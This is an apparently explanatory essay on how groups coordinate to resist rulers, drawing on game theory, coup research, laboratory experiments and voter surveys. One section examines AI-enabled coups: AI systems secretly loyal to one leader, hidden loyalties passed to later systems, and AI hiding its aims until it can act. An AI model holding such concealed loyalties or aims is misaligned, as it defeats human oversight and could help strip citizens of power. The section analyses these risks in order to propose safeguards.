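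Openness doesn't help much when people disagree about whether a breach has occurred. Suppose the ruler postpones an election because of a flood. The churches may consider this an excuse, while the unions consider it sensible. Even if the unions privately agree with the churches, the flood gives them a respectable excuse not to act and to keep whatever the ruler is paying them. A precise rule, such as a date by which voting must take place, makes that excuse harder to use. A court or commission can also help by ruling publicly on whether the act was a breach. Hadfield and Weingast consider such an institution essential to law, because people need a shared source for what counts as an offence. But the ruler then has a reason to capture the court or commission. Bandeira (2024) stresses that constitutional limits often depend on enforcers with their own interests, whom a leader can bribe or threaten.

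### Why a majority can stay silent

Weingast treats each group as a single actor, but a church or a union consists of people who each decide whether to take part. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, analyzes such decisions. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, and someone with a threshold of 5 will join once five others are protesting.

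Take two towns of ten people, who can all see how many are protesting.

| | Ana | Ben | Carl | Dina | Eli | Fay | Gus | Hana | Ivan | Jo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the first town | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Threshold in the second town | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

In the first town, Ana goes out to protest, but everyone else will join only after seeing at least two people protesting, so she stays alone. In the second town, Ben needs to see only one. He joins Ana, then Carl joins the two of them, then Dina joins the three, and the protest grows by one person at a time until all ten have joined. The towns differ only in Ben's threshold, which is two in the first and one in the second. This makes the average threshold 4.6 in the first town and 4.5 in the second, so someone who interviewed all twenty people might think the towns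 were nearly identical.

Macy and Evtushenko, in *Threshold Models Revised*, credit Granovetter with shifting attention from people's average interest in collective action to how that interest varies among them. The variation matters because if all ten people in a third town have a threshold of 1, they are on average far more willing to protest than people in the other two towns, yet nobody protests because nobody will go first.

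A minimal platform can help by letting people with different aims count one another as part of the same crowd. Suppose that in the second town Ana, Carl, Eli, Gus and Ivan belong to the churches, and the other five belong to the unions. If each side marches for its own programme and counts only its own marchers, Ana goes out, but Carl stays at home because he needs to see two others marching, and no union member will go first. With one shared demand, all ten march, because each person now counts marchers from both groups, even though nobody has become braver or angrier.

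A person's threshold depends partly on how much they dislike the ruler, which others may not know. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition seems weak. He called this preference falsification. Each person who pretends to be content makes the opposition look smaller, which gives others a reason to pretend too. In the first town, all ten people may want the ruler gone, yet the nine besides Ana may each assume that few others agree with her.

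Private opposition, even if unanimous, is therefore not enough to remove a ruler. People also have to know that others oppose the ruler and expect them to act on it. In the first town, a secret survey showing that all ten people opposed the ruler would change nothing. If a newspaper printed the result and everyone knew that everyone had read it, Ben might decide that he needed to see only one other person on the street before joining them.

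Kuran's theory also explains why some revolutions come as a surprise. If people hide their views, a slight increase in the opposition's apparent size can bring down a government that looked unshakeable, and a trivial event can cause that increase. Communist governments fell across Eastern Europe later in the year he published this, surprising their leaders, their opponents and most foreign observers. Nobody can measure thresholds reliably beforehand, so almost any uprising, or failure to rise up, fits some set of thresholds that a historian could propose later. This flexibility makes the theory persuasive but also hard to test.

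A ruler can't easily tell which of the two towns he governs, so he may punish a single protester severely or spend money on people who would never have protested. Would-be protesters can't tell which town they live in either, and some of them will end up like Ana.

### The bribe that nobody has to pay

In the second town, a ruler who knew the thresholds could stop the protest by paying one person. If Dina takes money to stay home, Ana, Ben and Carl go out, but Eli needs to see four people marching and sees only three. Paying Jo instead would achieve almost nothing, because the other nine would march anyway.

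A ruler may not even have to pay anyone to keep his opponents divided, because the threat to do so can be enough. Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2003), in *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, asked how rulers who stole from nearly everyone, such as Mobutu in Congo, stayed in power. In their model, citizens must cooperate to depose the ruler, but he can impose a punitive tax on whoever proposes it and give the proceeds to the people whose agreement the proposer needs.

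To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose farmers and miners each earn 10 a year, and the ruler takes 4 from each. The groups can remove him only if both agree, and removing him would be worth 8 to each, counting future years. If the farmers propose it, the ruler seizes everything they earn that year and offers the miners 9 of it. The miners prefer 9 to 8, so they refuse to help, and the farmers lose the 6 they would otherwise have kept. The farmers foresee this and never propose it. The miners don't either, because the ruler would seize their earnings and bribe the farmers. He therefore keeps taking 8 a year from the two groups without having to pay any bribes.

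In Weingast's game, the ruler pays the unions, and they are better off than they would be under a ruler who respected everyone's rights. Here both groups lose and get nothing in return. An observer looking for evidence of divide and rule, such as payments to a favoured group, would find none, because the ruler only threatens to make these payments and would have to make them only if someone resisted.

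Acemoglu and colleagues found that such rule is more likely when foreign aid or natural resources give the ruler plenty of money to buy off opponents. In the example, if removing the ruler were worth 15 to the miners, the farmers' income would not be enough to buy them off, but oil revenue could make up the difference. Short-sighted opponents also help the ruler, because they undervalue the years of freedom they would give up. The other favourable conditions are low average productivity and greater inequality between producer groups, since more productive groups are harder to buy off.

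But the threat works only if the miners believe that the ruler will pay. The economist Roger Myerson observed that a ruler who has defeated his rivals may no longer need broad support, and may then be tempted to ignore the people who helped him. If the miners expect him to crush the farmers and then turn on them, an offer of 9 may be worth much less than 9 to them. A ruler is therefore more dangerous to an alliance if he is known for keeping such bargains.

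An agreed limit also removes one of the ruler's advantages. In the farmers-and-miners example, he can deter others by punishing whoever first proposes resistance. If both groups have already settled on resisting the first cancelled election, nobody has to propose it, and the cancellation is their signal to act at the same time. He can still try to buy off one group beforehand.

### Which failures a minimal platform can cure

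Even an alliance that is sure of winning may fail to act because its members distrust one another. Myerson's argument also applies to a future ruler, because people who expect to go unrewarded after the victory may not help win it.

Suppose the churches are sure that they and the unions can defeat the ruler, but think there is a probability *q* that the unions will then take his place and treat them just as badly. With the payoffs from Weingast's game, victory gives the churches 7 if the unions keep their word and 1 if they don't. If the ruler has reduced the churches to 2, they should fight unless *q* is above 5/6, but if he has left them with 5, they should fight only if *q* is below 1/3. A ruler can therefore exploit distrust by treating the weaker members of an alliance fairly well.

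The models in this section identify four obstacles, and a minimal platform doesn't help equally with all of them.

| Obstacle | Example | What a minimal platform can do |
|---|---|---|
| No agreed trigger | Each group waits for the other to decide that the ruler has gone too far | Cures it, if the limit is clear and people can see a breach |
| Fear of moving first | Everyone would join a protest of two, but nobody will start one | Helps by making the visible crowd larger, but leaves the punishment for acting alone as it was |
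| Bribed partners | The unions get 9 for abandoning the churches | Removes the need for a proposer whom the ruler can punish, but doesn't make the bribe less attractive |
| Distrust about what follows victory | The churches expect the unions to become the next ruler | Does little if the demand is only to remove someone, and more if the limit binds the winners too |

The wording matters most for the last of these. "The ruler must go" and "nobody may rule without elections" are equally short, but only the second restricts whoever replaces him. Myerson argues that leaders who accept constitutional limits can have an advantage over would-be absolute rulers because their promises are more credible. A strong member of an alliance may therefore gain by limiting its own future power, because weaker groups would otherwise refuse to join.

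A promise to obey the rule may not be enough if the strong member will control the courts and the police after victory. The churches might want the unions to agree in advance on how soon the election will take place, who will run it, and who will command the police until then. Leaving these terms out makes the alliance easier to form, but the churches then have to trust the unions to behave well.

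## How many allies a power-seeker needs, and how AI could change the number

A ruler who tries to split his opponents also has to keep his own supporters together. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) cites a count of 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1945 and 2002, 205 of them in coups. Rulers therefore had more to fear from their own generals and ministers than from crowds. But the paper also reports Dorsch and Maarek's finding that popular unrest made coups more likely in sub-Saharan Africa, which suggests that protesters can bring down a ruler indirectly, by unsettling the people around him.

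### What supporters cost

Selectorate theory explains what a ruler has to give in return for support. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues developed it in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith extended it to revolutions in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008). The selectorate is everyone who has a real say in choosing the leader and might one day belong to the winning coalition. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members and the winning coalition a few dozen of its bosses.

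Suppose a ruler collects 1,000 a year and needs ten supporters. A rival offers the ten everything he would collect in his first year, or 100 each. But once he is secure, he will fill the ten places with his own favourites from the selectorate, and he can't credibly promise otherwise. If each year has a nine-in-ten chance of being followed by another, a supporter paid *z* a year can expect 10*z* in total by staying loyal. Someone who defects gets 100 now and then only a chance of a place in later years. With a selectorate of *S* people, that is worth

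100 + 9*z* × (10/*S*).

The ruler has to pay enough to make loyalty at least as attractive.

| Size of selectorate | A defector's chance of a lasting place | Yearly pay each supporter needs | What the ruler keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 899 |
| 20 | 50% | 18 | 818 |
| 10 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

All three rulers need ten supporters, but the first keeps about 90 per cent of the revenue and the last keeps nothing. Supporters accept less pay when many other people could do their job, because they know a new ruler might not keep them. In this example, doubling the ruler's revenue would also double the pay each supporter needed, since a rival could promise to share the extra money too.

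The size of the winning coalition mainly affects how the ruler rewards supporters. A ruler who needs only ten supporters can afford to give each a house, but one who needs half the voters will get more support per pound from roads and schools. These public goods also raise tax revenue by making citizens more productive. But some public goods, such as a free press and the right to meet, are dangerous to a ruler because they help people organise a revolt.

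A ruler under threat of revolution can therefore take away these freedoms or expand them to appease people. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that the choice depended partly on the government's source of income. Governments with income that needed little work from citizens, such as oil revenue or foreign aid, tended to cut public goods and become more authoritarian. Governments without such income tended to provide more public goods and democratise. If AI systems produced most of a country's wealth, their owners or the state might also have income that needed little work from citizens. Nobody has observed this yet, and oil differs from AI in many ways, but in both cases a ruler could repress people without losing much income, because he wouldn't need their work.

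*Power Tool or Dull Blade?* argues that the theory's two central groups are hard to identify in autocracies where formal rules for choosing a leader are missing or don't matter. It also finds flaws in how their sizes are measured, which cast doubt on the original book's findings about how long rulers survive. The idea that replaceable supporters are cheap doesn't depend on those measurements, but estimates of how many supporters a particular dictator needs probably do.

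### Soldiers who can change sides

An army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. In the traditional account, a ruler with dangerous enemies has to build a strong army and risk a coup. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, pointed out that a general who overthrows the ruler inherits the ruler's enemies.

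In a simple version of their model, a general's chance of winning a fight equals his share of the two sides' combined resources. Suppose he has 4 units of resources and the ruler's guards have 1, so a coup has an 80 per cent chance of success. Ruling is worth 1 to him and serving the ruler is worth 0.5. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by 0.1, and he gets nothing if either the guards or the enemy defeat him.

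| Enemy's strength | Chance that the general defeats the enemy | Value of staying loyal | Value of attempting a coup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 20% | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The general rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong, because seizing power is worth less if he will probably lose it straight away. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the main danger comes from uncertainty about the enemy's strength. If the ruler equips the army for a strong enemy and the general knows that the enemy is weak, the general can use that army to overthrow him.

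An army can also betray a ruler by doing nothing during an uprising. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine 2022) argues that dictators fear this from competent armies more than they fear a coup. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to risk their lives for the ruler unless a radical movement threatens the whole elite.

This is another argument for a short platform. Officers still have a future if the opposition demands only free elections, but they may return to the ruler's side if it also promises to abolish the army. However, a short platform leaves in place the officers who stood aside for the opposition, and they could stand aside again, or do worse, when someone moves against the new government.

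Singh, in *Seizing Power*, argues that coups are coordination games, based on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a review of the book, explains that in Singh's view officers mostly join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters who seize a radio station should therefore announce that the coup has already succeeded, and not spend time justifying it. Senior generals have an advantage because they have more influence over what other officers hear. Singh rejects the idea that coups resemble battles, which the stronger side wins, or elections, which the more popular side wins.

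The failed Soviet coup of 1991 fits this account. The plotters had much more force than Boris Yeltsin, but his side spread the impression that soldiers were abandoning the coup. The plotters came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament at the last moment.

Orbach finds the theory useful but thinks Singh goes too far in dismissing ideology and civilians. Seven of Singh's eight detailed case studies come from Ghana, and because his study starts in 1950, it leaves out some cases that fit the theory poorly. During the plot against Hitler in July 1944, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while he was alive, so claims of victory stopped being believable once people knew he had survived. In Japan in 1936, the emperor's opposition turned the army against a rebellion that some senior officers had favoured. In Turkey in 2016, rebels captured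 a major television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties condemned the coup even though they were Erdoğan's rivals.

A plot therefore depends on two groups: the few people who carry it out and the many who could stop it but don't.

### Which allies a ruler can safely keep

After a successful coup, the winners have to decide whether to keep one another in the ruling group. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models this choice. Each member of the group has a certain strength, and members who together hold more than half of the group's strength can permanently expel the rest. Everyone wants to stay in and, if possible, to share power with fewer or weaker partners. Members cannot make binding promises, so nobody will support an expulsion that would lead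 to their own.

Suppose a police chief has strength 3, a party boss 4 and a general 5. None has more than half of the total of 12, but any two could expel the third. If the general and the party boss expelled the police chief, the general would then hold 5 of the remaining 9 and could expel the party boss. The party boss foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would refuse for the same reason. All three therefore rule together as a self-enforcing coalition, even if they hate each other.

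Now suppose the general's strength rises from 5 to 10. The total is 17, so he has more than half by himself and expels both partners. This happens once his strength passes 7, the combined strength of the other two.

A fourth member can change the result again.

| Strengths | Who ends up ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three | In any pair, the stronger would expel the weaker |
| 3, 4, 10 | The 10 alone | 10 is more than half of 17 |
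| 3, 4, 5, 10 | The 3, 4 and 5 | Together they have 12 of 22, and they can trust the trio to last |
| 3, 4, 5, 13 | The 13 alone | 13 is more than half of 25 |

In the third row, the other three expel the strongest person, the 10, who would dominate them in a smaller group. They can safely combine because none of them could dominate the others afterwards.

If the members are almost equally strong, with no exact ties, the stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the previous size plus one. A pair is unstable because the stronger member can expel the other. A group of three is stable because expelling anyone would leave an unstable pair. Groups of four, five or six are unstable because some trio has more than half the strength and can safely rule without the others. In a group of seven, no trio is strong enough to do this. Four, five or six members would be, but their group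 would then shrink to three, so those who expect to be expelled next won't agree. Only that expectation keeps the seven together, and if one of them dies, a trio can expel the other three.

The model makes three assumptions that aren't quite true: everyone knows everyone's strength, expulsions take no resources, and the losers can't fight back later. In real dictatorships, a purge can fail, and a ruler may accept formal limits to make promises more believable, as Myerson suggested. Egorov and Sonin warn against mistaking such games for descriptions of actual regimes. But the model does show why counting allies can mislead, since a ruler with only two may be unable to get rid of either, while one with many may be about to lose most of them.

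### How AI could lower the number

In this model, AI matters because it could make one member of a coalition stronger without adding anyone else. A general who commands 10,000 soldiers can use their strength only if they obey, a limit that might not apply to a general who commands machines.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, describes three ways this could happen. First, AI systems that replace soldiers and officials could be loyal to a single leader. This doesn't require an obvious plot. In one of the report's scenarios, a military rushing to keep up with a rival buys robots that must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when they conflict. Second, somebody could build systems that appear to serve the public but secretly serve one person. If these systems helped develop later ones, the hidden loyalty could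 spread without anyone else having to know. Third, a few company executives or officials could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, weapons research or hacking.

These routes affect different people. Loyal machines would replace the soldiers who might refuse to take part or to stand aside. Secret loyalties would keep the people responsible for stopping a coup from knowing they needed to act. Exclusive access would replace many of the experts a plot would otherwise have to recruit, any of whom might expose it. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening, so controlling only part of an automated army might be enough.

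AI could have an even greater effect after a leader takes power. Rulers normally have to keep rewarding the supporters who brought them to power, but Forethought argues that a coup leader with sufficiently advanced AI could replace even close allies. The general in the example could accept help from the police chief and the party boss while his strength was 5, then discard them once it passed 7.

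Power could also concentrate more slowly, without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that if AI took over more of the work that states need from their citizens, governments would have less reason to respond to people's wishes. Each step, such as automating a slow tax office, might seem sensible, and no one would need to intend the overall result. People could lose their influence even if they kept the right to vote, because ignoring them would no longer do the state much harm.

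von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, examines the historical side of this claim by reviewing explanations for the spread of democracy. Many European countries adopted universal suffrage around major wars, when rulers needed mass armies, and industry gave educated workers more bargaining power. Von Knebel finds less support for the idea that rulers gave way because citizens had guns. Libyans were fairly well armed under Gaddafi, for example, but removing him still took NATO air power.

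If this history is right, being needed has protected people more than being dangerous has. Automation could then weaken democracy even in a country where nobody lost the right to protest. Von Knebel also mentions developments that could counter this effect. Autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside the state and make revolts harder to ignore, although they would also make many other kinds of violence easier. AI development still needs highly skilled people, but that doesn't help most workers. Modern democracy is also so recent that there are too few cases to support firm conclusions.

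The arguments combine facts about existing systems with predictions about future ones.

| Premise | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A few organisations build the most capable AI | True now |
| An AI system can hide its aims until it has a chance to act on them | Researchers have demonstrated this in experiments, but a secretly loyal army remains hypothetical |
| One project is far ahead of all the others | Not true of publicly available systems, but possible if AI speeds up its own development |
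| AI surpasses the best human experts in all the skills needed to seize power | A prediction |
| Machines can replace most soldiers, police and officials | A prediction |
| A state can prosper without most of its citizens' work | A prediction |

Forethought wrote in April 2025 that all three of its risk factors required AI far beyond what then existed, and that the first two also required governments or militaries to deploy it widely. AI has improved a great deal since then, but better AI doesn't by itself bring about that deployment. The slower route also depends on future developments, but it could begin before full automation, because each job that machines take over could make a government somewhat less dependent on its citizens.

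### Whom a power-seeker would still need

A ruler with an automated army would still need chips, electricity and people to maintain the machines. Other countries control some of these supplies. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced chips, and they rely on machines from the Dutch company ASML. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes keeping data centres and the chip supply chain spread across democratic countries for this reason. According to selectorate theory, the remaining helpers could also be expensive. A ruler who swaps 10,000 replaceable guards for ten engineers whom nobody else can replace may have to hand over everything, like the ruler in the last row of the first table.

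The strength of this objection depends on timing. Cutting off new chips wouldn't stop those already installed, so it would do little against a coup that lasted a week. Cutting the power would work faster, if the people at the power station were free to do it. Forethought also expects sufficiently advanced AI to do research and physical work, which could eventually include the ten engineers' work.

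Rivals with similar AI systems could provide a more immediate check. In the example with strengths of 3, 4, 5 and 10, the three weaker members have a combined strength of 12, so together they can stop the strongest. Forethought agrees that the danger is much greater with a single leading project, but still sees a serious risk with several. Company leaders or officials might misuse their positions in any of these projects, and a project that used AI to speed up its own research could pull ahead of its competitors. If the strongest member's strength rose from 10 to 13, the other three could no longer outweigh it.

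The AI systems themselves might refuse to help. Forethought recommends building them to obey the law, and expects pressure to do so, especially in the military. Such a system could be more dependable than a human official, who may want to know whether colleagues will refuse too, because it could refuse an illegal order regardless of what others did. In Granovetter's model, its threshold for refusing would be zero. It also wouldn't stand aside because a radio broadcast claimed that the coup had already succeeded.

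But thousands of copies of one AI system might all make the same mistake, which is unlikely with thousands of human soldiers. Every copy could fail at once if someone found a way around the system's training to obey the law, or had built in a secret loyalty. Forethought therefore wants militaries to buy AI from several suppliers, and independent teams to check systems for hidden loyalties. "Obey the law" is also a less clear instruction if a head of state controls the courts or can change the rules, so this safeguard works best against someone who has to break the law openly.

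Governments currently have considerable power over AI companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. The company had the better technology, but the government had legal authority and people to enforce it. A company leader who wanted to take over a state would have to overcome that authority, which existing AI systems can't simply override. This is less reassuring if the head of the government is the one seeking power. Forethought considers heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, and a president who can force a company to withdraw its models might also be able to demand private access to them.

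Those already in power might also resist. Forethought argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support safeguards now, while none of them knows who would win. A would-be ruler's allies have a similar reason, because helping him automate the army would mean helping to build their own replacement.

People who have a reason to resist may still not do so. Suppose the police chief and the party boss see that the general's strength will soon rise from 5 to 10. Together they have 7 of the current total of 12, so they can still expel the general. But the party boss would then be stronger than the police chief and could expel him next. The police chief loses his place either way, but he keeps it a little longer by waiting, so the general can go on buying machines.

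The police chief and the party boss could instead let the general stay but insist on a limit, so that nobody, including themselves, may control enough machines to outweigh the other two. This would preserve the stable arrangement all three started with, and the police chief wouldn't have to trust the party boss's good intentions. Forethought proposes a similar rule for governments, that no single person should direct enough military AI systems to stage a coup. The police chief and the party boss would need some way to count the general's machines, and they would have to impose the limit before his strength passed 7.

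## Experiments: do people defend a common rule against a power-seeker?

An agreed limit on power protects people only if they defend it even when doing so leaves them worse off. In Weingast's game, this is hardest for the group that the ruler pays to stay out. In *Communication and coordination in the laboratory collective resistance game* (2007), Cason and Mui had students play this game for cash. In a larger follow-up with 378 new participants, they let some groups play together for many rounds.

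Each group had a leader in the ruler's position and two responders in the positions of the churches and the unions, and nobody switched roles. Each round used the rules and payoffs given earlier, so a responder whom the leader paid gave up 2 points by joining a successful challenge.

The instructions didn't mention politics. "Person 1" picked an "earnings square", and the other two picked X or Y. Participants usually took home 25 to 40 US dollars at Purdue University, or 30 to 60 Australian dollars at Monash University.

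If the students had cared only about their own money, no paid responder would have challenged a leader in a group that met once, and a promise to do so would have been worthless. Without messages, the results were close to this prediction. In the 2007 experiment, leaders left both responders alone only 7 per cent of the time. When responders could send each other non-binding messages about their intentions, the figure rose to between 25 and 37 per cent, depending on whether the messages came before or after the leader chose. Rigdon and Smith replicated the finding in 2010.

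Leaders soon learned to divide their opponents. In the first ten rounds of the sessions that Cason and Mui analysed, responders defeated 69 per cent of the attempts to harm them both. After that, over 95 per cent of violations harmed one responder and paid the other.

### Why playing together for longer wasn't enough

Weingast expected people who meet repeatedly to protect each other, because each may need help later. Cason and Mui tested this by varying how long groups stayed together. In half of the conditions, the responders could also send each other a private message after the leader's choice, saying only whether they intended to challenge. The table gives average rates after the first 20 rounds.

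| How long a group lasted | Leader harmed someone, no messages | Leader harmed someone, with messages | Joint resistance to divide and rule, no messages | Joint resistance to divide and rule, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round | 93% | 75% | 7% | 15% |
| Eight rounds | 80% | 60% | 8% | 16% |
| Until an eight-sided die came up 8 | 88% | 53% | 10% | 27% |
| The whole session of 50 rounds | 67% | 44% | 14% | 22% |

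Without messages, leaders harmed someone in at least two-thirds of rounds, however long the group lasted. One reason is that leaders punished disloyalty. Among the eight-round games in which the leader kept harming people, nine began with only the paid responder resisting, and in eight of those the leader then made that responder the victim. Resistance by the paid responder could still succeed. In 30 other eight-round games, the leader tried divide and rule at least once but eventually left both responders alone, and in 26 of these a paid responder had resisted.

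Cason and Mui then tested whether fear of becoming the next victim was discouraging people from resisting. They ran more eight-round games without messages, but shuffled the responders' labels every round so that the leader couldn't tell who had refused a bribe. Bribed responders challenged 30 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent, and joint resistance rose from 8 to 25 per cent. The bribe was the same size as before, so many of the people who had taken it seem to have been motivated by fear as well as money.

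### Whose promise counted

Messages reduced violations in every condition, but who promised to resist mattered a great deal. The totals below combine all four conditions with messages and cover rounds in which the leader harmed one responder and paid the other.

| Who promised to challenge | Number of cases | Both then challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 461 | 0% |
| Only the victim | 1,107 | 2% |
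| Only the paid responder | 173 | 19% |
| Both | 571 | 59% |

A victim's promise had little effect on its own, since everyone already knew the victim wanted help. A promise from the paid responder was more informative, because a selfish person had no reason to make it. But paid responders promised to resist in only about a third of cases. Even when both players promised, at least one broke the promise about four times in ten.

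Richer conversation seems to have helped much more. In *Rich communication, social motivations, and coordinated resistance against divide-and-conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015), joint resistance reached 58 per cent when responders could write whatever they liked, compared with 15 per cent when they could send only restricted messages. Being able to explain themselves or ask each other for a commitment may make people's promises easier to believe.

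All this depends on privacy. In the 2007 experiment, some leaders could read the responders' messages and used them to decide whom to harm. Responders also wrote different things when they knew the leader could read their messages. Cason and Mui compare this with China's requirement that microblog users register under their real names, which critics feared would deter people from posting. A ruler who can read private conversations can find the people most likely to refuse a bribe, and either punish them or pay them more.

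Results also varied widely among sessions with identical rules. In the 50-round condition with messages, joint resistance averaged 89 per cent in one session and zero in another. This fits Weingast's model, in which the outcome depends on what people expect of each other. But each session had only three groups, so one unusually brave or timid group could change the session's average a lot.

The laboratory made resistance easier than it would be in most dictatorships. A responder who challenged alone lost 1 point, while a real dissident might lose a job or go to prison. Everyone also learned immediately what the leader had done, and only two people had to coordinate. But participants had not agreed on a rule beforehand, as citizens often have, and nobody had told them that picking a particular "earnings square" broke a constitution or an oath. The experiments therefore show how people respond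 when someone harms a stranger and offers them a share of the proceeds, but not how much more they would resist if they had already agreed on a limit.

### Voters who would have to cross party lines

Voters in a democracy do have such a rule. A voter whose own party breaks it is in much the same position as the paid responder, because the party offers policies the voter wants. General survey questions about democracy don't put people in this position. More than 85 per cent of Americans agree that democracy, whatever its problems, is better than any other form of government, but they don't have to give anything up to agree.

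In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) asked each of 1,691 American voters to choose between two invented candidates for a state legislature in 16 contests. Each candidate had a randomly chosen party, age, profession and other traits, plus one economic and one social policy. In some contests, one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, or telling the governor to ignore rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed. The opponent held a harmless position, such as having served on a scheduling committee. Because Graham and Svolik assigned everything at random, they could measure how many votes a candidate lost by holding an undemocratic position.

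On average, an undemocratic position cut a candidate's share of the vote from 50 to 38.3 per cent. Respondents were less likely to punish their own party's candidate than the other party's. When neither candidate held an undemocratic position, 63.1 per cent of respondents chose their own party's candidate. When their own candidate held such a position, 54.8 per cent still did, which means that about 13 per cent of the party's supporters had left. By comparison, 34 per cent of people who would otherwise have voted for the other party's candidate abandoned that candidate over an undemocratic position. Democrats and Republicans showed this double standard about equally.

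Ignorance doesn't explain the result, because the vast majority of the same respondents had recognised these practices as undemocratic when they rated a list of practices one to three weeks earlier. Candidates lost about 16 points for wanting to prosecute journalists, and about 10 for wanting to ban certain protests or rule by executive order. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than any of these violations.

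Random assignment also produced some odd candidates, such as Republicans with left-wing policies, whom voters could reject without giving up much. Graham and Svolik gradually removed the least realistic contests.

| Contests included | Vote share lost by the undemocratic candidate |
|---|---|
| All | 11.7 points |
| Only a Democrat against a Republican | 10.4 points |
| Also excluding candidates with identical policies | 7.3 points |
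| Also requiring the Republican to be to the right of the Democrat on both policies | 3.5 points |

The last estimate is the most relevant to American elections, but also the least precise. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −2.6 to 9.5 points, so it is compatible with no punishment.

Evidence from a real election supports the same conclusion. The evening before Montana's special election for the US House in May 2017, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Most absentee voters had already returned their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted the next day. Across 87 precincts, the assault reduced Gianforte's support among election-day voters by an estimated 3.6 points. The drop was largest in moderate precincts and close to zero in strongly Republican ones. He won by six points. This is a single incident in five counties,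 and some voters may have objected to his temper without thinking about press freedom.

Carey and colleagues ran a similar candidate experiment in 2018. They also found that voters punished undemocratic positions, but that other considerations, especially party, could outweigh this objection. In Britain, Andrew Eggers found that in constituencies where more was at stake for the parties, voters were more lenient towards politicians caught up in the 2009 expenses scandal. That scandal concerned money, so his study tests how voters weigh party against conduct in general.

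One objection is that the violations in the American experiment were too mild. Graham and Svolik chose mild violations because elected leaders who weaken democracy usually start with small steps that have a respectable justification. A supporter might think, for example, that redrawing electoral districts corrects an existing unfairness. When the researchers allowed for how undemocratic each respondent considered each position, the results barely changed. Even so, we can't infer from an experiment about polling stations how people would respond to a cancelled election. They might resist much more strongly, or the ruler's earlier steps might have left them less able to resist.

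The invented contests were also unusually clear. Respondents saw the undemocratic position beside the candidate's name, and nobody denied it or blamed the other side. A real candidate's allies would probably do both, so these figures may overstate how many people would defect. On the other hand, respondents answered the online survey alone, while voters in a real crisis would have time to talk to one another, as the students in the free-form chats could, and to hear from leaders they trusted.

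### Would you still join if your partner were in charge?

Members of an opposition alliance have to decide whether to help a partner whose policies they dislike, which is a different choice from the American voters' decision about whether to leave their own side. In *Committed or Conditional Democrats?*, Gandhi and Ong studied this choice in Malaysia, where one coalition had ruled for decades with the help of repression and unfair electoral rules.

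Four opposition parties had formed an alliance, Pakatan Harapan, to defeat it. Two of them were far apart on policy. The Democratic Action Party, or DAP, was a secular left-wing party supported mainly by ethnic Chinese and Indians, and it opposed the legal privileges of the Malay majority. Bersatu, a new party led by the former prime minister Mahathir Mohamad, supported pro-Malay policies and restricted full membership to Malays and indigenous peoples.

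In August and September 2017, Gandhi and Ong surveyed 1,277 supporters of the four parties by telephone. Over 95 per cent of opposition respondents thought it important that the governing party change from time to time, and over 90 per cent of the alliance's supporters said they would probably vote for it. The researchers then told all respondents that the alliance might win. One randomly chosen group heard nothing more, a second heard that the DAP would be the largest party and supply the prime minister, and a third heard the same about Bersatu.

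Among Bersatu's supporters, hearing that the DAP would lead reduced support for the alliance by 32 percentage points compared with the group that heard nothing about who would lead. Hearing that Bersatu would lead had no effect on the DAP's supporters. Gandhi and Ong think the difference arose partly because only Bersatu's supporters had other parties to turn to. They could return to the main ruling party, from which Bersatu had split, or vote for PAS, an Islamist opposition party outside the alliance.

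Amanah, another member of the alliance, was also small and new, but the prospect of a DAP government put off its supporters far less than Bersatu's. This suggests that Bersatu's supporters weren't simply afraid of being dominated by a larger partner. Amanah's leaders had long had good relations with the DAP. Supporters of PAS also reacted against the DAP, and two earlier alliances between those parties had collapsed over religion and politics. These comparisons suggest that policy mattered, although Gandhi and Ong can't rule out ethnic prejudice. Policy and ethnicity overlap so much in Malaysia that a survey can't easily separate them.

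The sample has weaknesses. Only 5.75 per cent of the people contacted took part, and those who did may have cared more about politics than most Malaysians. It included roughly 300 Bersatu supporters, split across three groups. Respondents were also reacting to a prediction they heard over the phone, months before they had to vote. The alliance had not yet published a common programme, so respondents had good reason to assume that whichever party led the government would decide its policies.

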